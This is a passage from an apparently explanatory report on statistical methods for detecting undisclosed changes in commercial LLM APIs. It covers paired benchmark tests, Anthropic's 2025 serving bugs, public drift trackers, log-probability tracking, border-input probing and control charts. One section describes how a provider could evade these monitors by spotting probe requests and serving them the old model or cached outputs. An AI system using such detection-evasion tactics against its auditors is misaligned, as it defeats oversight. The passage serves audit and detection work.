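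They also tried two rules of thumb from earlier work. One reports a degradation when accuracy drops by more than 2 points, and the other when at least 5% of scores flip. Both miss the 0.61-point drop, and the flip rule would report a degradation in the 8-bit model that went from wrong to right on slightly more questions than it went from right to wrong.

The largest drop was 39 points, in the 70B model with 4-bit weights. Spot checks with different serving software showed a much smaller drop, so Kübler and colleagues suspect a bug in the software they used for the main experiments. A provider that tested only the weights would miss such a bug.

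### What counts as one observation

Kübler and colleagues assume that the questions are independent draws from a wider population, and they test whether average accuracy over that population has fallen. Benchmark questions are often not independent. Five questions may refer to one passage, or several coding tasks may come from one project. If the new version misreads the passage, it can lose all five questions, and McNemar's test counts them as five independent losses.

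A cluster-robust standard error corrects for this. Let dᵢ be +1 if question i is lost, −1 if it is gained and 0 if its score is unchanged, and let d̄ be the average over all N questions. The formula adds up the deviations within each group g of related questions before squaring them:

SE = (1/N) × √( Σ over groups g of [ Σ over questions i in g of (dᵢ − d̄) ]² )

When every question is its own group, this gives the worked example's standard error of 1.0 point. If the 1,000 questions instead came from 200 passages with five questions each, and the differences for questions on the same passage had a correlation of 0.25, the variance would double (1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2). The standard error would rise to 1.41 points, z would fall from 2.0 to 1.41, and the p-value would be about 0.16.

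The correlation between the differences matters, not the correlation between the scores. Pairing already removes part of the clustering, since a passage so hard that both versions fail all five questions contributes five differences of zero. The formula becomes unreliable with fewer than a few dozen groups. A permutation test is an alternative in that case. It randomly reverses the signs of the differences, keeping each group together, and counts how often the resulting average is as large as the observed one.

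Repeated answers to one question raise a similar problem. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition used as a benchmark, has only 30 questions. Kübler and colleagues mention that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs it ten times, which produces 300 answers to the same 30 questions. If five runs of each version in the worked example gave identical answers, the 60 losses and 40 gains would become 300 and 200. The z statistic would rise from 2.0 to 4.5, although the repeated answers added no new information.

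Kübler and colleagues instead average the repeated scores for each question. Their permutation test randomly swaps the old and new averages, question by question. If k of m random rearrangements produce a drop at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1). They applied the test to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on AIME and GPQA, with 24 answers per question. It did not flag a plain rerun or an 8-bit attention cache. Cutting the context from 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 32,000 lowered accuracy by 7 points, which the test detected easily.

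The null hypothesis determines whether repeated answers count as new evidence. An auditor may only want to know whether an endpoint still behaves the same way on these 30 questions. If nothing has changed and the model samples each answer independently, then between an old and a new answer to the same question, the result is as likely to change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. McNemar's test on all the pairs then keeps its false-positive rate. A small p-value would be evidence that the endpoint had changed on some of the 30 questions, but not that it had become worse at mathematics in general. The test is no longer valid if the answers share a source of error, such as one faulty server handling a whole run.

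Checks that use the same questions also share the same baseline answers. With one answer per question on each side, the results of any two later checks have the correlation of 0.5 described earlier for a shared baseline. Averaging ten baseline runs reduces it to about 0.09. The permutation test then has to reshuffle individual answers, because an average of ten varies less than a single answer, so the two are not interchangeable. Repeated checks still need one of the corrections over time from the previous section. No correction can reveal a decline on ordinary traffic if the provider has tuned its model to the benchmark.

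### Three bugs that benchmarks missed

The 2025 incident at Anthropic shows how a serious fault can have little effect on an average score. Three bugs overlapped:

- From 5 August, the routing error described earlier sent some short requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming version with a context of one million tokens. The peak of 16% of requests came on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished installing it on its own platform on 16 September.
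- From 25 August to 2 September, a misconfiguration corrupted some output, for example by putting Thai or Chinese characters in English answers or obvious syntax errors in code. It affected Sonnet 4 throughout and two Opus models until 28 August.
- In late August, new code exposed a compiler bug that could remove the most probable next word from consideration. Anthropic withdrew the code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September.

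Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

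Anthropic does not say how much less accurate the misrouted answers were. If the gap were 20 percentage points, average accuracy would fall by 0.16 × 20 = 3.2 points with 16% of requests affected, and by only 0.16 points at the initial 0.8%.

For a model with 60% accuracy, an unpaired test with 80% power needs about 1,500 questions per period to detect a 5-point drop, about 3,700 to detect a 3.2-point drop, and about 1.5 million to detect a 0.16-point drop. A paired test needs about 1,000 questions for the 3.2-point drop if 13% of scores flip, and about 300,000 for the 0.16-point drop if 10% flip. Even the 1,000-question test would have had to run close to the peak, because the 16% share was for a single hour.

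A provider can avoid most of this dilution by testing each group of servers separately. On a group where every answer is affected, the score drops by the full 20 points, and even an unpaired test needs fewer than 100 questions per period. Outside auditors usually can't choose which server answers them. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems.

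Testing for a specific symptom can also reveal faults that barely change the average score. After the incident, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Thai script should almost never appear in an answer to an English question, so even a handful of cases is strong evidence of a fault.

Users provided another signal. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the routing error had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. That is much higher than the share of requests that were misrouted, because each person sends many messages.

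The choice of questions also affects what a benchmark can detect. Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip, since they add cost without helping the test. They ran the 8B model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark, with some randomness in the answers, and found 5,604 questions on which the score never changed. They report that a reduced set of 6,807 questions kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by an 8-bit attention cache. (The counts do not quite agree, since removing 5,604 questions should leave 6,428.)

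That advice suits quantisation, which tends to change answers that were already borderline. A server fault that corrupts answers at random can also affect questions the model otherwise always gets right. Failures on those questions are easy to notice because ordinary variation so rarely changes the answers. To catch faults like Anthropic's, a monitor should therefore keep the questions the model always gets right and drop only those it always gets wrong.

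The team has to choose these questions using separate runs, not the baseline run used in the comparison. If it keeps only the questions that the model got right in the baseline run, results can only change from right to wrong. Ordinary random variation would then almost certainly make an unchanged model fail the test.

### Public trackers that rerun coding tasks

Several public websites now rerun benchmarks on commercial models and publish the results. MarginLab's tracker tests Claude Code on a selection of tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering problems. It runs them in the command-line version of Claude Code, so it would also detect faults in the product around the model. It records the pass rate, token use, cost, running time and number of tool calls.

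*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a news article, gives alarm thresholds of 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. These numbers correspond to one day, one week and four weeks at 50 runs a day. If the runs are independent, the earlier pass rate is known exactly to be 55% and the drop lasts for the whole period, the tracker would detect real changes this often:

| Period | Runs | Threshold in points | Chance of detecting a 5-point drop | Chance of detecting a 3.2-point drop |
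|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 50 | 13.8 | 11% | 7% |
| Week | 350 | 4.8 | 53% | 27% |
| Four weeks | 1,400 | 2.3 | 98% | 75% |

A daily chart with no alarms is therefore almost no evidence that the model is unchanged. The daily threshold matches a standard 95% interval at a pass rate of 55%. The same formula gives 5.2 and 2.6 points for the two longer periods, so the published thresholds for those periods are slightly too narrow. The error is larger if the reference rate is uncertain. Comparing one week of 350 runs with another requires a threshold of about 7.4 points, and using 4.8 would produce a false alarm about 20% of the time.

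These calculations treat each run as a new task drawn at random. Ofir Press, who co-authored the original SWE-bench benchmark, said in a Hacker News discussion reproduced on the website frontpage that the tracker appeared to run a subset of 50 tasks once a day. If the 50 tasks stay the same, their pass rate should vary less than the formula assumes.

Suppose the model always solves 20 of the tasks, never solves 15, and has an even chance on the other 15. The average pass rate is still 55%, but chance variation has a standard deviation of only 3.9 points, compared with 7.0 when tasks are drawn at random. The daily threshold could then fall from 13.8 points to about 7.6 with the same 5% false-positive rate. This requires estimating each task's pass rate from earlier runs and comparing new results on the same tasks with those estimates. The 1,400 runs would still cover only 50 tasks, which is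 a narrow basis for claims about general programming ability.

Press recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day and averaging the scores. The repeats would reduce the randomness in each task's result, and the additional tasks would make the results more representative. This would require 30 to 60 times as many runs.

Another participant in the discussion pointed to a statistically significant drop of about 4 percentage points over the previous month. If that came from comparing two independent sets of 1,400 runs with pass rates near 55%, the p-value would be about 0.03. That is modest evidence when the tracker tests for daily, weekly and monthly drops. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day could be as high as 15%. The periods also overlap, since successive weekly results share six of their seven days and one unlucky day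 affects the monthly result for four weeks. When the weekly and monthly charts both show a drop, the same few bad days may have caused both.

A second tracker, AI Stupid Level, accumulates evidence over time. Its *AI drift detection* lists 75 detectors, each following one model on one set of tests, and reports that none has raised an alarm. Each detector starts after ten days of results and applies a Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the control charts discussed later, to daily medians. The lack of alarms could mean that the models are stable or that the detectors are insensitive, and running the detectors on a deliberately weakened model would help show which.

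The site also tests for sudden collapses every hour. According to AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 5*, it sends two fixed test prompts and compares the results with the previous week's using Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances. At a one-sided 5% level, 168 hourly tests would produce about eight false alarms a week for each unchanged model. The site records an incident only when the fall is both large and statistically significant, which should remove many of these false alarms but also makes small declines harder to detect.

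## Hourly tests of 189 commercial model endpoints

Continually rerunning a benchmark is expensive. DailyBench tested five models four times a day but ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* presents a far cheaper method that needs only one token of output per request. The researchers used it to monitor 189 endpoints (each being one model offered by one provider) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes. The method includes a statistical test with a clear false-positive guarantee, but the researchers used a different rule for this monitoring, with an unknown false-positive rate.

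### Comparing whole answers

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed an earlier method that needs only the text of a model's answers. An auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a trusted reference. The reference can be a copy of an open model that the auditor runs, or the same endpoint at an earlier date. The null hypothesis is that the endpoint and the reference produce the same distribution of answers.

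The test uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Singh also ran on census data. For text, Gao and colleagues define the similarity of two answers to the same prompt as the number of positions where they have the same token. Then:

MMD = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the endpoint's sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two samples)

If the distributions are identical, MMD averages zero. This measure treats each position separately, so it can miss a change that affects only which words occur together.

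To get a p-value, an auditor with a copy of the reference model can draw many pairs of samples from it and count how often their MMD is at least as large as the observed value. An auditor without a copy can instead shuffle the collected answers between the two samples. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models with a hidden statistical watermark. When Gao and colleagues compared eight unmodified models with themselves at the 5% level, the false-positive rate was between 4% and 7%.

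In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints from nine providers, all serving Meta's Llama models. Providers commonly run these models at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both versions at the 1% level. This rule needs no correction for running two tests. If the endpoint matches one version, the chance of rejecting that version is at most 1%, and the chance of rejecting both can't be higher. The researchers did apply a Bonferroni correction when they tested an endpoint on three sets of prompts. They also repeated the tests on different samples of the collected answers and flagged an endpoint only if it failed at least half the repeats.

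The audit flagged 11 endpoints: all four from Perplexity, all four from Amazon, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Eight of the 11 failed every repeat, and the other three failed between 58% and 75% of repeats. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose four endpoints passed. The test's false-positive rate sometimes exceeded the nominal 1%. On programming prompts, the test rejected the unmodified 32-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B about 10% of the time. Requiring half the repeats to fail gives some protection against such false positives.

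A flagged endpoint is different from the reference but not necessarily worse. Fireworks' version of Llama 3.1 8B solved 68% of the programming problems, compared with 67% for the reference, while Perplexity's solved 6%. Gao and colleagues collected the programming answers from Groq's version of the same model on at most four dates between 31 July and 27 August, so the sample could mix answers from before and after a change to the service.

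### One token and its probabilities

Before a language model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampled answer shows only which token the model picked. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the highest probabilities (log probabilities), which contain much more information. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned between 5 and 20 log probabilities.

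Log probability tracking sends the letter "x", requests one token of output and records the log probabilities. After collecting the same number of responses in two periods, it compares them as follows:

1. List every token that appears in any response. If a response omits one of these tokens, fill the gap with the lowest log probability in that response, since the missing value cannot be higher.
2. Average each token's log probability within each period.
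3. Take the absolute difference between each token's two averages, then average these differences over all n tokens.

S = (1/n) × Σ |ā₁ᵢ − ā₂ᵢ|

Suppose only two tokens appear. Their average log probabilities are −0.2 and −2.0 in the first period and −0.3 and −1.6 in the second. Then S = (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.25.

Log probabilities vary between identical requests, so S is above zero even when nothing has changed. A permutation test measures how large S can get by chance. It pools the responses from both periods, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates S. If nothing has changed and the order of the responses carries no information, the real split is as likely as any other, so the real S ranks among the top 5% of splits at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of the log probabilities.

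The paper calculates the p-value as the share of random splits whose S is at least as large as the observed S. With 1,000 random splits, this share is exactly zero in about 1 in 1,000 tests of an unchanged endpoint, causing a false alarm however strict the threshold is. Adding one to both the count and the total, as Kübler and colleagues do, solves this by keeping the p-value above zero.

The researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure sensitivity. It contains 58 altered versions of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The alterations include fine-tuning for 1 to 512 steps, removing some of the weights, and adding random noise to them. The score is the AUC, the probability that comparing an altered model with the original gives a larger test statistic than comparing the original with itself.

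| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs are for one response per prompt per hour at GPT-4.1 prices. Each comparison in the benchmark used ten responses per prompt from each model. Collecting ten new responses every hour with log probability tracking would cost about $1.40 a year.

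The first two intervals overlap, but the methods differ more clearly on small changes. Log probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 when a model had lost 0.1% of its weights. The algebra questions reached the same AUC at a loss of about 6%, and Model Equality Testing at 50%. All three methods were poor at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and changes the model much less.

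An AUC does not show how many false alarms a particular threshold would produce. TinyChange also satisfies the permutation test's assumption by design, because it draws the responses for each comparison at random from a large pool. Hourly responses from a live service, by contrast, arrive in a fixed order, and server conditions change over time.

### How many false alarms to expect

The researchers monitored the 189 endpoints for a combined 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hourly tests. The number of possible tests may be higher, because the more than 1.7 million responses they collected suggest more than one request per hour. If no endpoint had changed, 375,000 tests at a threshold of 0.05 would have produced about 18,750 false alarms. Overlap between tests would cluster these alarms, as in the simulations by Ackerman and colleagues, but would not reduce the expected number.

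Limiting the expected number of false alarms to one requires a p-value threshold of 1/375,000, or about 0.0000027. A permutation test needs about 375,000 random splits to produce a p-value that small. Running that many for every test would take about 140 billion splits, although a program could stop a test early if the first few hundred splits showed nothing unusual.

The number of responses also limits how small the p-value can be. There are 184,756 ways to split 20 responses into two groups of ten. Swapping the two groups leaves S unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/184,756, or about 0.000011. This is four times the required threshold, so a test with ten responses per period could never raise an alarm. With 24 responses per period, there are about 32 trillion splits, so this limit no longer matters.

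### The rule used in the field

For the live endpoints, the researchers calculated S each hour for two adjacent windows of 24 responses. They reported a suspected change when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean. They estimated the running mean and standard deviation from 100 values of S, and did not calculate p-values.

An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities have changed by a typical factor of about 2.7. Requiring a change this large excludes small shifts, so the sensitivity measured on TinyChange does not apply to the field results. The 12-deviation condition adjusts the threshold to each endpoint's usual variation.

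If S followed a normal distribution, a value 12 standard deviations above the mean would almost never occur by chance. The probability is about 2 in 10³³. But server faults and changes in traffic can produce extreme values far more often than a normal distribution predicts. Cantelli's inequality gives a limit that holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

P(S is at least k standard deviations above its mean) ≤ 1/(1 + k²)

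For k = 12, the limit is 1/145, or about 0.7%, which would allow nearly 2,600 false alarms in 375,000 tests. The real number is probably much lower, but the rule does not guarantee this.

Even Cantelli's limit requires the true mean and standard deviation, and the running estimates may be poor. A hundred consecutive values of S use only 147 hourly responses, enough for about three separate pairs of windows. Even if all the responses are independent, the difference between the averages of two adjacent windows has a correlation of 0.94 with its value an hour later. A few quiet days can therefore make the estimated standard deviation too small, so that an ordinary fluctuation afterwards looks extreme. Requiring S to exceed 1.0 prevents some of these false alarms.

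The rule could also miss real changes, depending on which 100 values it uses. No value in a set of 100 can be more than 9.9 standard deviations above the set's mean, so the running estimates must exclude the current hour for S to reach the required 12. If they use the 100 hours immediately before it, the rule could still miss an abrupt change. S rises gradually after such a change because each hour adds only one new response to a window of 24. The rising values enter the running estimates and inflate the standard deviation, so from the fourth hour S can no longer reach 12 standard deviations above the mean, even if the log probabilities have no random variation. In the first three hours, S reaches at most an eighth of its final value, so it would pass 1.0 only if that final value were at least about 8. Ending the running window a day earlier would avoid the problem, but the paper does not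 specify where the window ended.

The 37 suspected changes affected 29 endpoints from seven providers. The average rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Chutes had the most changes, with 11, while Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 per endpoint per year. OpenAI had none in 6.9 endpoint-years. At the average rate, it would have had about six, and the chance of having none would have been about 0.3%. OpenAI's models may have been more stable, or their log probabilities may have varied more, which would make a 12-deviation jump less likely.

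Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes. A provider can change the version it serves even when a model's weights are public. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

No provider has confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes, but some are supported by more than a threshold crossing. Two appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model. On a DeepSeek model served by Crusoe, a different token became the most probable one after the suspected change. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers think this was a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

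### When the order of responses matters

The permutation test requires the responses to be exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that rearranging them would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent responses from an unchanged system meet this requirement, but responses from a live service often do not, because those collected close together share the same conditions.

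Server load and the type of chip can change the answers of an unmodified model. Other users' requests can too, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), if the model is a mixture of experts. Such models send each token through only part of the network, and other requests can affect which part. The paper cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different answers.

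Suppose a provider's servers are busy on Friday and quiet on Saturday. A 24-hour window covers a full daily cycle, so differences between day and night largely cancel out, but the difference between Friday and Saturday remains. Random splits mix responses from both days, so the real split looks unusual even though the model is the same.

Routing can have a similar effect if a provider sends more requests to one type of chip at weekends. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* counts any systematic difference in outputs as a change, including one caused by hardware, so detecting a permanent move to new chips is a true positive. A weekly variation in traffic is harder to classify, and an auditor who wants to ignore it has to include it in the null hypothesis.

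Correlation between neighbouring responses, or autocorrelation, causes false alarms even without a weekly pattern. In the simplest model, each hour's deviation from the mean is ρ times the previous hour's deviation plus new random noise. Over a long window, this multiplies the variance of the average by:

(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) = 1.5/0.5 = 3 when ρ = 0.5

The true standard error is then √3, or about 1.73, times the one a standard z-test uses. The usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors is therefore only 1.13 true standard errors, so an unchanged endpoint exceeds it about 26% of the time instead of 5%. For two adjacent windows of 24 responses, the exact figure is about 24%. A permutation test has much the same problem, because shuffling breaks up the correlation and makes the random splits vary too little.

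A stricter threshold reduces the number of false alarms but makes the gap between the nominal and actual rates much larger. The table shows the expected number in 375,000 z-tests with long windows:

| Threshold | Independent responses | Autocorrelation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18,750 | 97,000 |
| 0.001 | 375 | 21,500 |
| 0.0000027 | 1 | 2,500 |

One solution is to leave more time between responses. If the hourly correlation is 0.5 and follows this simple model, responses six hours apart have a correlation of only 0.016, but collecting 24 of them takes six days. Another solution is to shuffle whole days, which preserves the correlation within each day but needs many days of data, since ten days on each side again allow only 184,756 splits. Control charts such as CUSUM, covered in the next section, add up small deviations over time, but their thresholds must also allow for autocorrelation.

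Karvonen and colleagues set the threshold by pooling measurements from systems known to be acceptable, which run on different chips and software. They flag only results outside the pool's range. Pooling widens this range, which makes small changes harder to detect. For one mixture-of-experts model, pooling results from two types of chip made a temperature of 1.1 harder to distinguish from the correct 1.0. This approach also requires a trusted copy of the model. Without one, an auditor could use the endpoint's past results, but would have to assume that the endpoint had not changed while they were collected.

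### Prompts on the border between two tokens

Most endpoints do not return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* introduces a method for these endpoints called Black-Box Border Input Tracking, or B3IT. It looks for border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most probable. At temperature zero, small numerical variations decide which of these tokens appears, so the answer differs between requests. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, so that the same token appears every time.

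Low temperatures greatly strengthen this effect because the model divides each token's score by the temperature before converting it to a probability. Suppose two tokens are tied and a change to the model raises the score of one by 0.05. The odds between them go from 1:1 to only 1.05:1 at a temperature of 1, but to about 148:1 at a temperature of 0.01. The paper proves that as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change to the weights becomes easy to detect from a prompt whose top tokens are tied and nearly impossible to detect from a prompt with one clear top token.

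To find border inputs, B3IT sends very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. It found at least one border input on 102 of 131 commercial endpoints (78%). The auditor then samples each border input many times and records which tokens appear. In later checks, the test raises an alarm if a token appears in only the original samples or only the new ones.

If k tokens are equally likely and the responses are independent, the false-positive rate for one prompt satisfies:

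P(false alarm) ≤ k(1 − 1/k)ⁿ¹ + k(1 − 1/k)ⁿ²

where n₁ is the number of baseline responses and n₂ the number of new ones. The two terms limit the chance that one sample or the other misses a possible token. The researchers used five prompts, with 50 baseline responses and three new responses for each. With two tied tokens, three new responses are all the same 25% of the time, and the test then raises a false alarm. Across five independent prompts, the false-positive rate would be 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%.

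Eight new responses per prompt would reduce the false-alarm rate across all five prompts to about 4%, and 17 would reduce it to about 1 in 13,000, or less than one false alarm per year of hourly checks. These figures hold only if the tokens are equally likely and the responses are independent. If one token appears 90% of the time, eight responses miss the other 43% of the time. Three requests that reach the same server at the same moment may give the auditor little more information than one.

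For continuous monitoring, the researchers used a different rule, based on the total variation distance between the token frequencies in the old and new answers. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in frequency, so it is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the samples share no tokens. They averaged it over the prompts and reported a change if the average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for an equal period.

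If two tokens each made up half the baseline, an unchanged model gives an average distance of about 0.25. The distance reaches 0.5 only if the three answers agree on all five prompts, which happens on about 0.1% of days. Four such days in a row are extremely unlikely if the days are independent, but a lasting change in traffic or routing could cause an alarm. The rule may also miss small changes. If a change only makes the model always return the same one of the two tokens for each prompt, the distance settles at about 0.5, and small imbalances in the baseline determine whether it is above or below the threshold. A replacement model that produces entirely new tokens gives a distance close to 1.

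The researchers found border inputs on 53 of 93 candidate endpoints, monitored them once a day for 23 days, and flagged eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had redirected that model to a newer version on 23 January, and the researchers suggest that the other two providers may have done the same. The evidence for this is much weaker, because Together's changelog doesn't cover other providers.

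In a new test on TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model Equality Testing at temperature zero reached 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. At the prices of the endpoints in the field study, hourly checks with B3IT would cost an average of $0.52 a year per endpoint.

### Evading or blocking the tests

A request with a single-letter prompt and a one-token limit is easy to spot, so a provider could send these requests to the old model while everyone else gets the new one. The provider could also store the old log probabilities and return them whenever the same prompt arrives. Auditors could switch to longer prompts, since storing answers to every possible prompt would take too much memory, but this would raise their costs. The researchers argue that a provider caught doing this would damage its reputation more than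 one that had simply failed to announce an update.

Providers can also block the tests without trying to deceive anyone, by no longer returning log probabilities or by refusing requests for very short answers. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, although not on its own API. Two models on Amazon's Bedrock service had hidden reasoning, so their first token was not visible and B3IT could not test them.

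A test of the first token can't detect changes that only affect later tokens. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times by raising the probability that the model stops, and the first token might not change. Rare faults are also easy to miss. Anthropic's routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests, so 24 independent responses would have only an 18% chance of including at least one affected request.

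For open-weight models, Karvonen and colleagues offer a method that is harder to evade because it works on ordinary prompts, so a provider can't easily tell which answers an auditor will check. The auditor runs the provider's answer through a trusted copy of the model, using the same random seed, the number that determines the random choices. More than 98% of the tokens should match. With 300 tokens of output, the test distinguished 4-bit models from the original almost perfectly. If the provider does not share its seeds, the auditor can send requests at temperature zero, which needs no seed. Outside auditors can't use this method on closed models because they have no copy to compare with.

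## Control charts on long conversations

Most of the tests described so far judge each batch of outputs separately, so a change too small to stand out in any one batch can go undetected for weeks. Control charts, which factories use to monitor production, are designed for continuous streams. The simplest is the Shewhart chart, which usually raises an alarm when an observation is more than three standard deviations from the baseline mean. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up smaller deviations until they amount to strong evidence.

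### A CUSUM by hand

A CUSUM first standardises each observation xₜ using the baseline mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, so that yₜ = (xₜ − μ₀)/σ₀. It then keeps one running sum for increases and another for decreases, both starting at zero. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the recursion:

C⁺ₜ = max(0, C⁺ₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k)

C⁻ₜ = max(0, C⁻ₜ₋₁ − yₜ − k)

The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting the allowance k at every step pulls the sums back towards zero while nothing has changed. The usual k is half the shift the monitor should detect, so k = 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. A negative sum only means that recent data look normal. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that resetting it to zero lets the chart respond quickly when a shift begins.

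Suppose a model normally refuses 10% of test prompts and the monitor sends 100 prompts a day. If the answers are independent, the daily number of refusals has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, ten days might look like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 9 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 13 | 15 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
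| y | −0.33 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| C⁺ | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 1.33 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 4.17 | 5.33 |

The chart raises an alarm on day 10. A Shewhart chart would need 20 refusals in one day, and even a separate daily check at the 5% level would need 16. The CUSUM also suggests that the change began after day 4, when the sum was last at zero. Refusals have averaged 14.2 a day since then.

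### From run length to false-alarm probability

The chapter gives average run lengths for this setting, assuming independent, normally distributed observations and a known baseline. The first row is the average time to a false alarm and the others are average detection delays:

| Shift in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
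| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

When the average run length is long, the time to a false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution, as Pollak and Tartakovsky show in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*. The run length of 465 therefore translates into a false-alarm probability for any number of checks n:

P(false alarm within n checks) ≈ 1 − e^(−n/465)

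The probability of at least one false alarm is about 6% over 30 checks, 19% over 100 and 54% over 365. The true figure for 30 checks is slightly lower because the cumulative sums start at zero and take time to build up. By a standard approximation, raising the alarm threshold h to about 6.4 would reduce the probability over 100 checks to 5%, but the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation would rise from about 10 observations to 13.

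Likelihood ratios give a more cautious bound. For normal data, yₜ − 0.5 is the log-likelihood ratio comparing a mean that has risen by one standard deviation with the original mean. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) proves that a CUSUM of these log ratios has an average run length above e^h. For h = 5, this guarantees an average of at least 148 observations for the upper sum alone, while the actual average is about 930.

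These run lengths get much shorter if the baseline is wrong. A mean estimated from 25 independent observations is typically off by 0.2 standard deviations, which by the same approximation cuts the run length from 465 to about 190. Underestimating the standard deviation by 10% has a similar effect. False alarms at different times are also dependent because they share the same estimated baseline, as *Profile monitoring of random functions with Gaussian process basis expansions* (2025) points out for control limits based on past data.

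Wider limits can compensate, as the textbook chapter shows for the EWMA chart, which tracks an exponentially weighted moving average and performs much like a CUSUM. With a baseline of 100 observations, widening the limits from 2.94 to 3.38 standard deviations of that average keeps the run length above 465 for about 90% of baselines.

Skewed data also cause extra false alarms. SigmaXL's software help page *CUSUM ARL* reports a simulation in which strong skewness cut the average number of observations before a false alarm from a nominal 370 to about 161.

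### Page–Hinkley and ADWIN

The Page–Hinkley test is a CUSUM without a fixed baseline. It compares each observation with x̄ₜ, the average of all observations so far. To detect an increase, it calculates:

Uₜ = Uₜ₋₁ + xₜ − x̄ₜ − δ

It raises an alarm when Uₜ exceeds its lowest value so far by more than a threshold λ. The constant δ is the allowance. If a fixed baseline mean replaced x̄ₜ, this would be the upper CUSUM in the original units.

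The running average gradually absorbs a real change, which is a serious problem early in a stream. Suppose δ is half a standard deviation and a score rises permanently by one standard deviation after ten observations. The expected rise in U then peaks at about 1.7 standard deviations. After 100 stable observations, the same change would produce a peak of about 19. AI Stupid Level's detectors start after ten days of results, so they could easily miss a change in their first weeks.

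ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent observations and tries different ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a bound ε, it reports a change and drops the oldest data. For parts with n₀ and n₁ observations:

ε = √((2/m) × σ² × ln(2/δ′)) + (2/(3m)) × ln(2/δ′), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here σ² is the variance within the window, and δ′ is the permitted error rate divided by the window length to account for the many possible splits. The bound applies to independent observations between 0 and 1.

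### A test on 100-turn conversations

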